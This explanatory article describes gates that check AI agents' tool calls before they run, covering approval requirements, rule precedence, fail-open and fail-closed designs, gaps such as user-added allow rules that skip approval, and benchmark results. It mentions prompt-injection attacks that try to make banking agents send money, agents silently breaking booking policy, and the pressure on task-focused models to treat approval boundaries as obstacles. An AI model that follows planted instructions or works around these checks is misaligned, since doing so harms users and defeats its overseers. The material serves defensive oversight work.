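# Approval requirements and policy rules before an AI agent's tool calls: what they block, what they miss, and how they fail when they overlap

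## What is a check before a tool call?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are outside functions that send an email, pay an invoice or change a booking, for example. The model only produces text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, reads that request and runs the function. A pre-tool control, or gate, is a check that the harness makes after the model proposes a call and before the function runs. Companies use gates because many calls, such as sending a payment or deleting a file that has no copy, are hard to undo.

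### One turn of an agent

An office agent has three tools, `send_payment`, `send_email` and `delete_file`. A manager asks it to pay a supplier's March invoice. The harness passes the request to the model along with a description of each tool and its parameters. The model picks `send_payment` and fills in the payee, the amount and a memo line. The harness sends the call to the payment service, which executes it. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model then proposes another call or replies to the manager. One request can take dozens of these turns.

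Microsoft described the same path in April 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It pointed out that the standard includes no check, before a tool call runs, on whether the agent may call that tool with those arguments at that time.

A gate supplies that check, and it can be a very ordinary piece of code. In the kit that GitHub publishes for building agents on its Copilot assistant, the gate is a function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments, the time and the working directory, and it returns one of three verdicts:

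- *allow*: the tool runs as normal;
- *deny*: the harness blocks the call and shows the user a reason;
- *ask*: the harness puts the call to the user, who approves it or turns it down.

If the function returns nothing at all, the call runs.

An agent can continue its task after a call is refused. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put gates in front of a simulated airline's booking tools. When a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a rejection message with a reason instead of the tool's result. The model can then plan again. An *ask* verdict requires an answer first, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the run as pausing until a person approves or rejects the call.

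A gate can crash, so somebody has to decide whether the tool call still runs when it does. Reddy and colleagues let the call through and log the error, so that a bug in a gate does not stop legitimate work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the opposite and blocks the action if its automatic reviewer breaks down or times out, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Blocking seems better for an agent that pays invoices, although the office then cannot pay anybody while the gate is down.

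### Approval requirements and policy rules

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), defines an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation. An approval requirement is a rule that holds a call until that confirmation arrives. The simplest kind covers a whole tool. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's developer guide, *人間の介入(HITL)*, gives one example in which cancelling an order always needs approval and another in which sending an email needs approval only if the subject line meets a condition. AWS's customer guidance, *Secure agent tool usage*, recommends a human checkpoint for high-risk operations that change something, and lists deletions and financial actions that go ahead without review as a sign of an immature deployment.

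A policy rule is a written condition that makes the gate refuse, hold or allow any call that meets it. A rule that holds a call is effectively a conditional approval requirement, so the two controls are not fully distinct. In practice, an approval requirement leaves the decision to a person who looks at the particular call, while whoever writes a rule that refuses calls decides all of them in advance.

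Policy rules differ a good deal in what they read. A phrase rule matches words or patterns in the text of a call or request. The documentation for Claude Code, the coding agent made by Anthropic, has a worked example: a short script takes the shell command that the agent has proposed, searches it for the text `rm -rf` (which deletes a folder and everything in it) and returns *deny* if the text is there. A state rule checks the call against current records. The cancellation gate of Reddy and colleagues looks up the reservation and refuses to cancel it unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already flown make it eligible. They write a gate as a function:

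g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A phrase rule is roughly this function without the database state. Calls to cancel a refundable ticket and a non-refundable one can differ only in the booking number, so a rule that reads only the text can't tell them apart. The state rule reads the booking record, so it can distinguish them even if the customer describes the booking falsely.

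State rules work only if the gate can read the records and the policy can be written as a yes-or-no test that a program can run on them. Reddy and colleagues say their method does not cover policies that require legal interpretation, human judgment or resolving an ambiguity.

The office agent will have two controls. The first is an approval requirement that makes every `send_payment` call wait for the finance manager. Its trigger, the condition that makes a rule fire, is the tool's name. The second is a phrase rule that refuses a call to any of the three tools if the call's text contains "wire transfer" or "transfer funds". A payment with the memo "Invoice 2291" triggers only the approval requirement. An email that instructs the bank to make a wire transfer triggers only the phrase rule. A payment with the memo "wire transfer, March" triggers both, so the harness needs an order of precedence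 to reach one verdict. A call that deletes the contracts folder triggers neither.

### Prompts, tool limits, sandboxes and judges

The manager could also have written "never pay anyone without approval" into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. That changes what the model is likely to propose, but it does not stop a call once proposed. If the model fails to follow the instruction and there is no gate, the payment goes out. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and instructions in the prompt do not change what the program allows.

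Microsoft tested a setup that relied on safety instructions alone with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and reported violations in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios. The exact rate should not carry much weight, because this was a small internal test published to introduce a Microsoft product that does the checking. It is much less doubtful that instructions sometimes fail. Reddy and colleagues' airline agent had a written policy to follow and still proposed calls that broke it.

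A limit built into a tool is different from a check before the call. In the simulated shop that Reddy and colleagues used for comparison, the tool for cancelling an order first checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If not, it returns an error and changes nothing. They call the airline's cancellation tool policy-permissive because it carries out any well-formed call without an error, even one that the policy forbids. A gate in front of the shop's tool only repeats a check that the tool already makes, and for such cases they advise leaving the gate out or writing the policy into the tool. That advice is sound when the same people run the agent and the tool. But the Model Context Protocol also permits tools hosted by outsiders, which the agent's operator may be unable to change. A gate is then the closest substitute for a built-in limit that the operator controls.

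A sandbox restricts what running code can reach, such as the network or the folders it can write to. In Codex, the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. In guidance for its Claude Code users, the University of Vermont distinguishes permission rules from the sandbox by where they are enforced. Permission rules run inside the Claude Code process before a tool starts. The operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every program they start, regardless of what the command does.

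This makes a sandbox stronger than a phrase rule in one important respect. Anthropic warns that a rule on command text covers the way the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program itself. It refers readers to the sandbox for restrictions that must not depend on the text. But a sandbox does not check whether an action is appropriate. If the office agent can reach the payment service at all, the sandbox allows a payment to the wrong supplier as well as the right one.

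An LLM judge is a language model that reads a proposed action and returns a verdict on it. Like a rule, it is applied before the action runs, but it can also weigh circumstances that no rule covers. These judges are already widely used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that reviews each tool call in place of a prompt to the user. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic introduced the classifier partly because people stop paying close attention to what they approve when they face a steady stream of prompts, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports. Codex similarly uses a separate agent to grade requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI keeps that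 agent apart from the working one because a model optimized to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

Reddy and colleagues distinguish their gates from judges. The gates are deterministic, so the same call against the same records always gets the same verdict, and anyone can read the condition that produced it. A judge is another call to a model, and its verdict can vary from run to run. If a rule is badly written, though, a deterministic gate will repeat the same error every time.

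### Misses and false blocks

A gate can fail by allowing a call it should have stopped (a miss) or by stopping a legitimate call (a false block). The table shows the four possible outcomes for the office agent's phrase rule.

| | The rule stops the call | The rule lets the call through |
|---|---|---|
| **The call breaks policy** | Correct block: an email that orders the bank to make a wire transfer nobody authorised | Miss: a call that deletes the contracts folder |
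| **The call is legitimate** | False block: an email that answers a customer's question about paying by wire transfer | Correct pass: an email that confirms a meeting |

Deleting a folder is out of scope for a rule about transfers. The approval requirement on payments does not cover the deletion either, so it counts as a miss for the two controls together, and this combined miss is what will matter to the owner of the contracts.

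An *ask* verdict can't be placed in the table until the person answers. If the finance manager approves a fraudulent payment, the result is a miss, even though the gate held the call. If she rejects a genuine invoice, the result is a false block. If she approves it after two hours, the only harm is the delay, which a count of misses and false blocks doesn't include.

Sorting calls into the four cells also requires knowing which calls were right. Reddy and colleagues determined this from their test tasks, each of which comes with a reference sequence of calls. They counted a rejected change as a true block if it was absent from the reference sequence and as a false block if it was included. An audit like this examines only the calls that a gate stopped, so it can't count misses, which are among the calls that went ahead.

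### Two benchmarks: τ²-bench and AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on gates comes from two sets of test tasks. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test serves that customer using a set of tools and a written company policy. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can read with six tools and change with six others. In retail and airline, the agent succeeds if it told the customer what the customer needed to know and left the database in the correct final state (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). τ²-bench therefore measures whether an agent gets a customer's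 business done within the rules.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the material the agent reads as it works. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking). In the banking setting, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker tries to make it send as much money as possible to another account. The first version paired 97 user tasks with the attacker goals in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900 combinations. Code checks the outcome, because an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool a language model grading it. The benchmark yields three figures: the share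 of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, the share of security cases in which it still solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

A gate that does well on one of these benchmarks may do little on the other, since a rule about refundable fares doesn't stop an agent from following a planted instruction to empty an account. Both benchmarks also rely heavily on the final state of the data, which is the same whether a call was refused or is still waiting for approval. This makes approval requirements awkward to test with either benchmark.

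## How is one decision made when several rules match?

A gate has to return a single verdict on each call, even when the matching rules give different ones. The office agent's payment with the memo "wire transfer, March" triggers both the approval requirement, which holds it, and the phrase rule, which denies it. If the accounts team adds a third rule that allows any payment under $1,000 to a supplier already on file, an $800 payment to such a supplier with the same memo gets the verdicts *ask*, *deny* and *allow*. Whether the payment goes through depends on how the gate combines them.

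### Ways to combine verdicts

Under *first refusal wins*, the gate runs its checks in order and stops at the first refusal. The phrase rule refuses the payment, and the accounts team's rule can't override that refusal. The order of the checks doesn't change the outcome, but it can change whether someone is asked for approval. If the approval requirement comes first, the finance manager may approve a payment that the next check then refuses.

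*Deny overrides allow* gives the same result here. The gate collects the verdicts of every matching rule, and a single *deny* outweighs any number of *allow* verdicts. But the scheme must also specify where *ask* ranks. An $800 payment with the memo "Invoice 2291" triggers only the approval requirement and the accounts team's rule. The manager sees this payment if *ask* outranks *allow*, but otherwise it goes out without her.

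Under *highest priority wins*, each rule has a number, and the gate follows the matching rule with the highest number. Under *narrower scope wins*, a rule for one team or project overrides a rule for the whole company. The accounts team's rule is the narrowest of the three, so both payments go out, including the one that the company-wide phrase rule would block.

| Scheme | $800, memo "wire transfer, March" | $800, memo "Invoice 2291" |
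|---|---|---|
| First refusal wins | Refused | Held for approval |
| Deny overrides allow | Refused | Held or allowed, depending on the rank of *ask* |
| Highest priority wins, with the accounts rule on top | Allowed | Allowed |
| Narrower scope wins | Allowed | Allowed |

A gate can also check its rules in order and return the verdict of the first one that matches, even if that verdict is *allow*. In this scheme, called *first match wins*, the order of the rules replaces the priority numbers.

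For an agent that pays invoices, a refusal that no other rule can override seems safest, but then nobody can make an exception without editing the rule that produced it.

### Agentao, CUGA, Azure and GitLab

Real systems mix these schemes. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness whose decision function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the active policy:

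D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → {allow, prompt, deny}

*Prompt* is their word for *ask*. The function works through its sources in a fixed order:

1. It denies the call if a built-in safety check marks it as unsafe.
2. It denies the call if the run is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. It denies the call if a restriction for this particular run matches.
4. It goes through the rules of the host application and returns the verdict of the first match.
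5. It does the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it prompts if the tool's own settings require confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

The first three steps can only refuse a call. Jin and colleagues put a run's own restrictions there so that a broader *allow* rule cannot cancel them. At step 4, the first matching rule in the list decides. If the office agent's approval requirement is listed above the phrase rule, the wire-transfer payment goes to the finance manager and the gate does not check the phrase rule. If the phrase rule is a restriction on the run, the gate refuses the payment at step 3.

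Agentao is designed to refuse whenever it is unclear whether a call is authorized, and it does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools. But at step 6, a known tool that no rule mentions will run unless its own settings require confirmation. The safety of a newly added tool therefore depends on whoever chose that setting.

CUGA is an open-source agent from IBM that acts by writing code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system scans the code for tool calls and pauses the run if it finds one that needs approval. If several approval policies match, only the one with the highest priority applies. Operators can also configure automatic approval, so if one matching policy requires a person and another approves automatically, a person reviews the call only if the first policy has higher priority.

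CUGA settles some conflicts between its Intent Guards differently. These guards block forbidden requests before the agent starts planning. If several match a request by similarity of meaning, a language model picks the most appropriate one. On a benchmark of 26 back-office tasks, success rose from 46.2% with no policies to 78.2% with five. Shlomov and colleagues credit an Intent Guard, better tool descriptions and step-by-step instructions, so the gain isn't evidence about approval priorities.

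Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* sets out three scopes for rules in Azure SRE Agent, the company's agent for looking after cloud systems. An administrator writes the global rules, which can allow, ask or deny. Rules for one custom agent or one conversation can only allow, and any user can add a rule for a conversation. The gate checks for a global *deny* first, then for an *allow* from any scope, then for a global *ask*. A narrower rule can therefore cancel an approval requirement but not a refusal. If the office agent ran on this system, any user could add an *allow* for `send_payment` to a conversation and skip the finance manager's approval. Microsoft intends this option for tools that a user has already validated, which is reasonable for a command that reads a log but much less so for payments.

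Hooks and the run mode also affect the outcome. Hooks are scripts or LLM judges that run before the policies and take precedence over them, so an *allow* from a user-defined hook overrides even a global *deny*. Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs every override. The run mode then determines what happens after an *ask* verdict. In Review mode the agent pauses, while in Autonomous mode the system approves the call automatically. An approval requirement written as a global *ask* therefore doesn't block any calls in Autonomous mode, although it still appears in the settings.

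GitLab, a software development platform, gives each tool one of three modes: Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a beta feature in which a project's rule overrides its group's rule but must be at least as strict, so teams can set local rules without loosening a company-wide one. The documentation is inconsistent about tools that have no rule. Its table of defaults requires approval for tools that write or delete, but a later sentence gives the default as Always Allow. It is safer for an administrator to set the mode explicitly.

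GitLab enforces the three modes in its chat and in code editors, but not for flows (its automated multi-step jobs) when they run on CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. On a runner, the runner's own permissions apply instead.

GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes a bug that produced a similar gap. Rules for command-line and editor chat sessions had no effect because the software looked up the setting for web sessions instead. That setting was usually empty, so the gate defaulted to asking the user for approval. An administrator who had allowed a tool noticed the unnecessary prompts, but a denied tool would also have prompted the user instead of being refused.

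### When the gate itself fails

A gate *fails open* if it lets calls through when it breaks down, as the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues do. It *fails closed* if it blocks them, as Codex's automatic reviewer does.

A system may not fail the way its documentation describes. GitLab documents its gate as failing closed, meaning the agent receives no tools if rule lookups keep failing. But GitLab's *[FF] duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, an internal rollout ticket, records a known code path where an error left the list of denied tools empty, which dropped the administrator's refusals. The ticket lists a fix among the conditions for switching the feature on.

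A gate may also have no rule for a tool. GitLab's *Enforce HITL tool governance for background Duo flows* describes planned rules for jobs that run without a person present. Developers removed *ask* as an option for these jobs because nobody is there to answer. For now, a tool without a rule is allowed so that existing jobs keep working. GitLab plans to reverse this default at general release, after a trial phase in which administrators can write their rules.

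Even a gate that works perfectly may lack a fact it needs, and whether a rule then fails open or closed depends partly on how it was phrased. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a written policy into two types of rule. A *precondition* blocks a call until its condition is true, and a *forbidden* rule blocks a call while its condition is true. If a supplier's record is empty, "No payment until the supplier is verified" blocks the payment, but "No payment while the supplier is under investigation" lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

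### The life of an approval

An approval starts when the harness pauses the run and sends someone a request. In GitLab's chat, the request is a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and Approve and Reject buttons. Agentao adds a confirmed call to the list of calls to execute and returns an unconfirmed one to the model as cancelled.

Approvals also differ in how many calls they cover. In Agentao, an approval covers one proposed call, which has its own identifier. An *allow* rule that an Azure user adds to a conversation covers every matching call in that conversation. GitLab's *UX Proposal* describes two kinds of agent, a chat agent that asks each time it uses a tool and a flow that asks before it starts. A person who approves a flow presumably agrees to calls whose arguments don't exist yet.

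In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues made a customer's confirmation expire after one attempt to change something, rather than at the end of the conversation. In one airline run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool returned a data-format error. The agent retried the same booking without asking again, and the gate blocked the retry. The agent then apologised and transferred the customer to a human.

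Yu and colleagues defend this result by arguing that an agent that retries on its own can drift away from what the customer approved. That reasoning is sound for retries that change something, but this customer had agreed to exactly this booking and did not get it. A gate could compare the retry's arguments with those the customer approved and allow the retry if they are identical. For payments, however, this could charge the customer twice, because a payment that appears to have failed may have gone through.

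One confirmation may also have to cover several changes. If the finance manager answers "yes" to a list of three invoices, that answer could count as three approvals or as one. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details and obtain a "yes" before "any actions" that update the database, which allows both readings. Without a gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's changes broke the encoded policy if each change needed its own confirmation, and 36.8% did if one confirmation covered the whole announced list. In retail, the figures were 30.8% and 13.6%. A company that installs such a gate should state in its policy which reading applies, because the gate will enforce one of them on every call.

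### Rules that never decide anything, and rules that block too much

In an ordered list, a rule can lose its effect because of the rules above it. Write Mᵢ for the set of calls that match rule *i*. Rule *j* never decides a call if

Mⱼ ⊆ M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mⱼ₋₁

If the earlier rules give a different verdict, rule *j* is *shadowed*. The term is also standard for firewalls, which filter network traffic through similar ordered lists. Suppose the office agent's list starts with the approval requirement for all payments, followed by a rule that refuses payments above $10,000. A $50,000 payment then goes to the manager, and the second rule is never applied. The phrase rule in the same position is only partly shadowed, because it still decides about emails. If the earlier rules give the same verdict, rule *j* is redundant, and its failure can go unnoticed (masking).

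NOMOS avoids shadowing because its rules can only block. Their order can change which rule appears in the error message, but not whether the call runs. It is unclear how often shadowing occurs in other agents' policies. Yu and colleagues note that two related systems, FORGE and Progent, can check rules for overlap or redundancy, but found no published counts of what such checks catch.

Rules that only block can still fail, depending on the agent's tools. Suppose a rule blocks some tools until a condition is met, such as "the customer has proved who they are", and only a tool can satisfy that condition. Let *E* be the set of tools that can satisfy the condition, *T* the set that the rule blocks until then, and *S* the set that the agent has.

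- If E ∩ S = ∅, the agent has no tool that can satisfy the condition, so the rule blocks its calls forever. The compiler produced an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tools.
- If E ∩ S ⊆ T, the rule blocks every tool that could satisfy it. A retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The compiler turned it into a rule that blocked all tools until then, including the two customer look-ups that perform the authentication. No conversation could get past this point.

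Two rules that are each fine alone can also produce this deadlock together. One rule might block payments until the agent has emailed the supplier, and another might block emails to suppliers until a first payment is on record. NOMOS tests each rule separately, so it misses such pairs. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules that deadlock each other, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem. To find these cases, the compiler would have to check the whole set of rules for loops.

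The opposite defect is a rule that never fires. For AgentDojo's Slack setting, the compiler attached a check on an argument named `recipient` to several tools that have no such argument. The gate treated the missing argument as harmless, so the check never blocked a call. The rule file appeared to protect those tools, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through calls the check should have covered. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader check, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

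A rule that never fires is more dangerous than a deadlock, because nobody complains about it. A deadlock is obvious immediately because the agent can't do its job.

### NOMOS: from a written policy to a gate

NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes. The first splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model turns each clause into candidate rules by choosing a condition for "block when …" from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared. Because the output varies, the model does this five times. The third pass checks each candidate against the tools and their arguments, without a language model, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. A majority vote over the five extractions then removes the unstable candidates, and the fourth pass writes out the rules that remain. A finished rule has five parts:

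r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The predicate is the condition the gate tests, and the clause is the policy sentence behind the rule. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a *forbidden* rule on the tool that changes flights, with "the cabin is basic economy" as its predicate. While the agent works, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't count.

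Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench with a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B. Of the candidate rules it extracted, 29 of 79 for the airline (36.7%) and 7 of 53 for retail (13.2%) had a structural defect. These totals combine five extractions of each policy, so a defect that appeared in all five is counted five times. The final sets, with 10 rules for the airline and 5 for retail, are small mainly because the vote merged duplicates.

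A second experiment is therefore more informative. Yu and colleagues took one fresh pool of candidates for each policy, switched off one check at a time and examined the resulting rules. With all checks on, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function.

| Check | Defect it looks for | Defective candidates, airline / retail | Result when only this check is off |
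|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blocking | The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 / 4 | One retail rule that deadlocks every conversation |
| Satisfiability | No available tool can satisfy the rule | 5 / 0 | One airline rule that no tool can satisfy |
| Arguments | The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 / 1 | Three airline rules that cannot function |
| Write scope | The rule demands confirmation for mere look-ups | 5 / 0 | One airline rule that holds look-ups for approval |
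| Wildcards | The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 / 2 | One extra airline rule, which functions but is too broad |

With every check off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Yu and colleagues call the test behind these counts independent of the checks. It is independent in that it inspects the finished rules, but its definition of a rule that cannot function closely follows the first three checks in the table. The experiment shows convincingly that these defects reach the finished rules if nobody looks for them, but not how many other defects remain.

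Candidate rules still needed checking when a stronger model produced them. A frontier model, which Yu and colleagues do not name, produced 91 candidates for the airline. Six of them referred to an argument that the tool does not have. Another became a finished rule that required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used. This rule would have refused every call, but the gate dropped it on loading.

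### A rule that refused 95.9% of payment requests

Structural checks can't verify that a rule matches the policy's meaning. During development, Yu and colleagues compiled the telecom policy of τ²-bench, which requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time the agent should send one.

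A replay, which runs the rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate, exposed the fault. In the conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The condition was wrong only for the payment-request tool, so deleting the whole rule would have removed a working control on the other tool.

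The 95.9% is more a warning sign than a rate of false blocks, because a completed task may include illegitimate calls and a recorded agent can't change its plan after a refusal. Yu and colleagues flag any pairing that refuses at least 90% of calls from completed tasks, a threshold they chose with the telecom rule in mind. No airline or retail rule reached it. The closest refused 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because the agent had relied on one confirmation to make a second change.

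The replay missed a less extreme error. The airline rule on basic economy flights also refuses cabin changes that keep the same flights, though the policy permits them. An audit found four such refusals that were plainly wrong. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

### What the compiled gate did in tests

The gate cut the share of changes that broke the encoded policy from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) on the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Yu and colleagues scored the changes with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate scored by its own rules would look perfect. After an audit, they added two retail clauses missing from both sets of rules, and the gate's retail figure rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The results still exclude violations of any clause that neither set contains.

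The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, because the gate refused 226 attempts, 61% of them for a missing confirmation. Airline task success still rose, from 39.2% to 47.6% on a single try and from 20.0% to 32.0% on all five tries. The gain is statistically clear for two, three or four successes in a row but not for one or five. Retail success changed little, from 52.4% to 50.2%.

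AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each setting. In banking, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 cases without the gate and in none with it. When no attack was present, the gate lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this drop could be chance. In Slack, the share fell much further, from 90.5% without the gate to 14.3% with the final rules. Those rules accept only a channel, person or link that the user has named, and much ordinary Slack work involves ones that the agent finds by reading. The τ²-bench results are better evidence for the method, because the policies came with the benchmark and Yu and colleagues did not write them with particular attacks in mind.

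Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with an LLM verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change. They rebuilt the verifier from the description of an existing system, PolicyGuard. On a single try at the airline tasks, the verifier solved 47.2% and the gate solved 47.6%. The verifier solved more tasks five times in a row (38.0% to 32.0%), but the difference is within the noise.

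The verifier and the gate differed more clearly in speed and model calls. An average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier and 21.3 with the gate. The verifier made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate made none and took about three microseconds per decision. When the verifier used a locally run model, its rate of five successes in a row fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. A company that can't send its customers' conversations to an outside model would therefore have reason to prefer the gate. The comparison comes from the gate's developers, who have not released its code, so nobody else can yet repeat it in full.

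## What do hard-coded rules block, and do agents then finish their tasks?

Yu and colleagues' compiled gate raised success on the airline tasks and left retail success about the same, even though refusing calls might be expected to prevent an agent from finishing some tasks. Much of the difference between airline and retail comes from what a tool does when it receives a forbidden call.

### Forbidden changes that return no error

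A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket. She says she booked it last night, which would make it eligible, but she booked it three weeks ago. The agent accepts this and calls the cancellation tool. The tool checks that the reservation exists, sets its status to cancelled and reports success, and the agent tells her the cancellation is done.

Reddy and colleagues use the term "silent policy violation" for cases where an agent breaks a rule in its instructions, a permissive tool carries out the change, and no error appears. In their airline tests with gpt-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. That figure probably includes some ordinary mistakes, such as a change the agent forgot to make.

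Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because a deployed agent serves each customer once and its operator sees no error message that would prompt a second try. Repeated runs are possible in testing, where a tester can run a task five times and compare the results with the right answer.

A gate can catch the violation because of what it reads. In the notation introduced earlier,

g(`cancel_reservation`, this booking, the airline's records) = reject

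The customer's story is not among the inputs, so it can't affect the verdict.

### Four gates on an airline's booking tools

Reddy and colleagues put four such gates in front of the airline tools of τ²-bench.

| Gate | Calls it checks | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation | The fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown make the booking ineligible |
| Baggage | Changing the bags on a reservation | The call misprices free bags or removes bags against policy |
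| Passenger count | Changing the passengers | The number of passengers would change |
| Read before write | Any change to a record | The agent has not read that record in the current session |

The last gate presumably also needs a log of the agent's earlier calls, since a booking database doesn't normally record what an agent has read.

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks five times without gates and five times with them, for 250 runs per condition. A second model, gpt-4.1, played the customer. The benchmark scores a run by replaying its calls on a fresh copy of the database that has no gates, so the researchers first deleted the refused calls from the record. Otherwise, the replay could have made changes that the gates had blocked.

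With Reddy and colleagues' gates in place, successful runs rose from 74 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). When they repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But the repetition used the same 50 tasks on which they had chosen the gates. They acknowledge that a cleaner test would freeze the gates and try them on new tasks.

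A gate can help only if it fires. At least one gate fired on 26 of the tasks, and there success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it went from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The overall gain is therefore roughly

Δ ≈ p × Δ_fire

where *p* is the share of tasks on which a gate fires and Δ_fire is the gain on those tasks. With *p* = 0.52 and Δ_fire = 19.2 points, this accounts for 10.0 of the 12.4 points.

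The formula also shows how the choice of tasks can inflate a result. The same gates added 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they had many silent violations. An airline whose customers seldom ask for forbidden changes should expect a much smaller gain, possibly less than 12.4 points.

The gates improved consistency even more than average success. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs all succeed is estimated as

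C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. An agent that solves a task three times out of five scores 60% for *k* = 1, 30% for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 5. Averaged over the 50 tasks, the results were:

| Runs that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

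The agent solved 4 of the 50 tasks on every run without gates and 13 with them. This makes sense because the gates always give the same verdict, so they prevent mistakes that the model makes on some runs but not others.

OpenAI's gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, proposed changes that the gates blocked in 43 of 250 runs. With the gates, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test. Three tasks got worse after a gate fired. Reddy and colleagues had selected the four gates using the cheaper model, and they take these losses as a sign that gates tuned on one model can block too much on another. This result makes it plausible that better models still need such gates, but it is too weak to show how much they gain.

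### How often each gate was right

The gates differ greatly from one another, which the overall gain does not show. Reddy and colleagues compared every refused call with the reference sequence for its task. They also included in this comparison a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they had tried but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share correct |
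|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The cancellation gate produced half of all refusals, all of them correct, and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Judged only by the rise in success from 29.6% to 42.0%, both gates would have seemed worth deploying.

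Before any agent runs, a developer can look for a gate like the baggage one by replaying calls known to be correct and checking whether the gate blocks any. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents, ran this check on its hand-written gates. Of 116 correct calls, 27 reached a gate, and no gate blocked any of them. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a gate that wrongly refuses one call in ten would still pass all 27 about 6% of the time.

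Developers can also use recorded calls to repair gate code. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, in which a language model writes the checking code from the airline's policy. The developers ran the code on logged calls and showed the model up to 16 that the code had flagged. The model then corrected bugs such as reading an error message as a customer record. On airline tasks held back from this process, the code flagged 1.4% of correct changes, down from 11.3% before the repairs. A person would probably find many of the same bugs, but only if someone collected and read the refusals.

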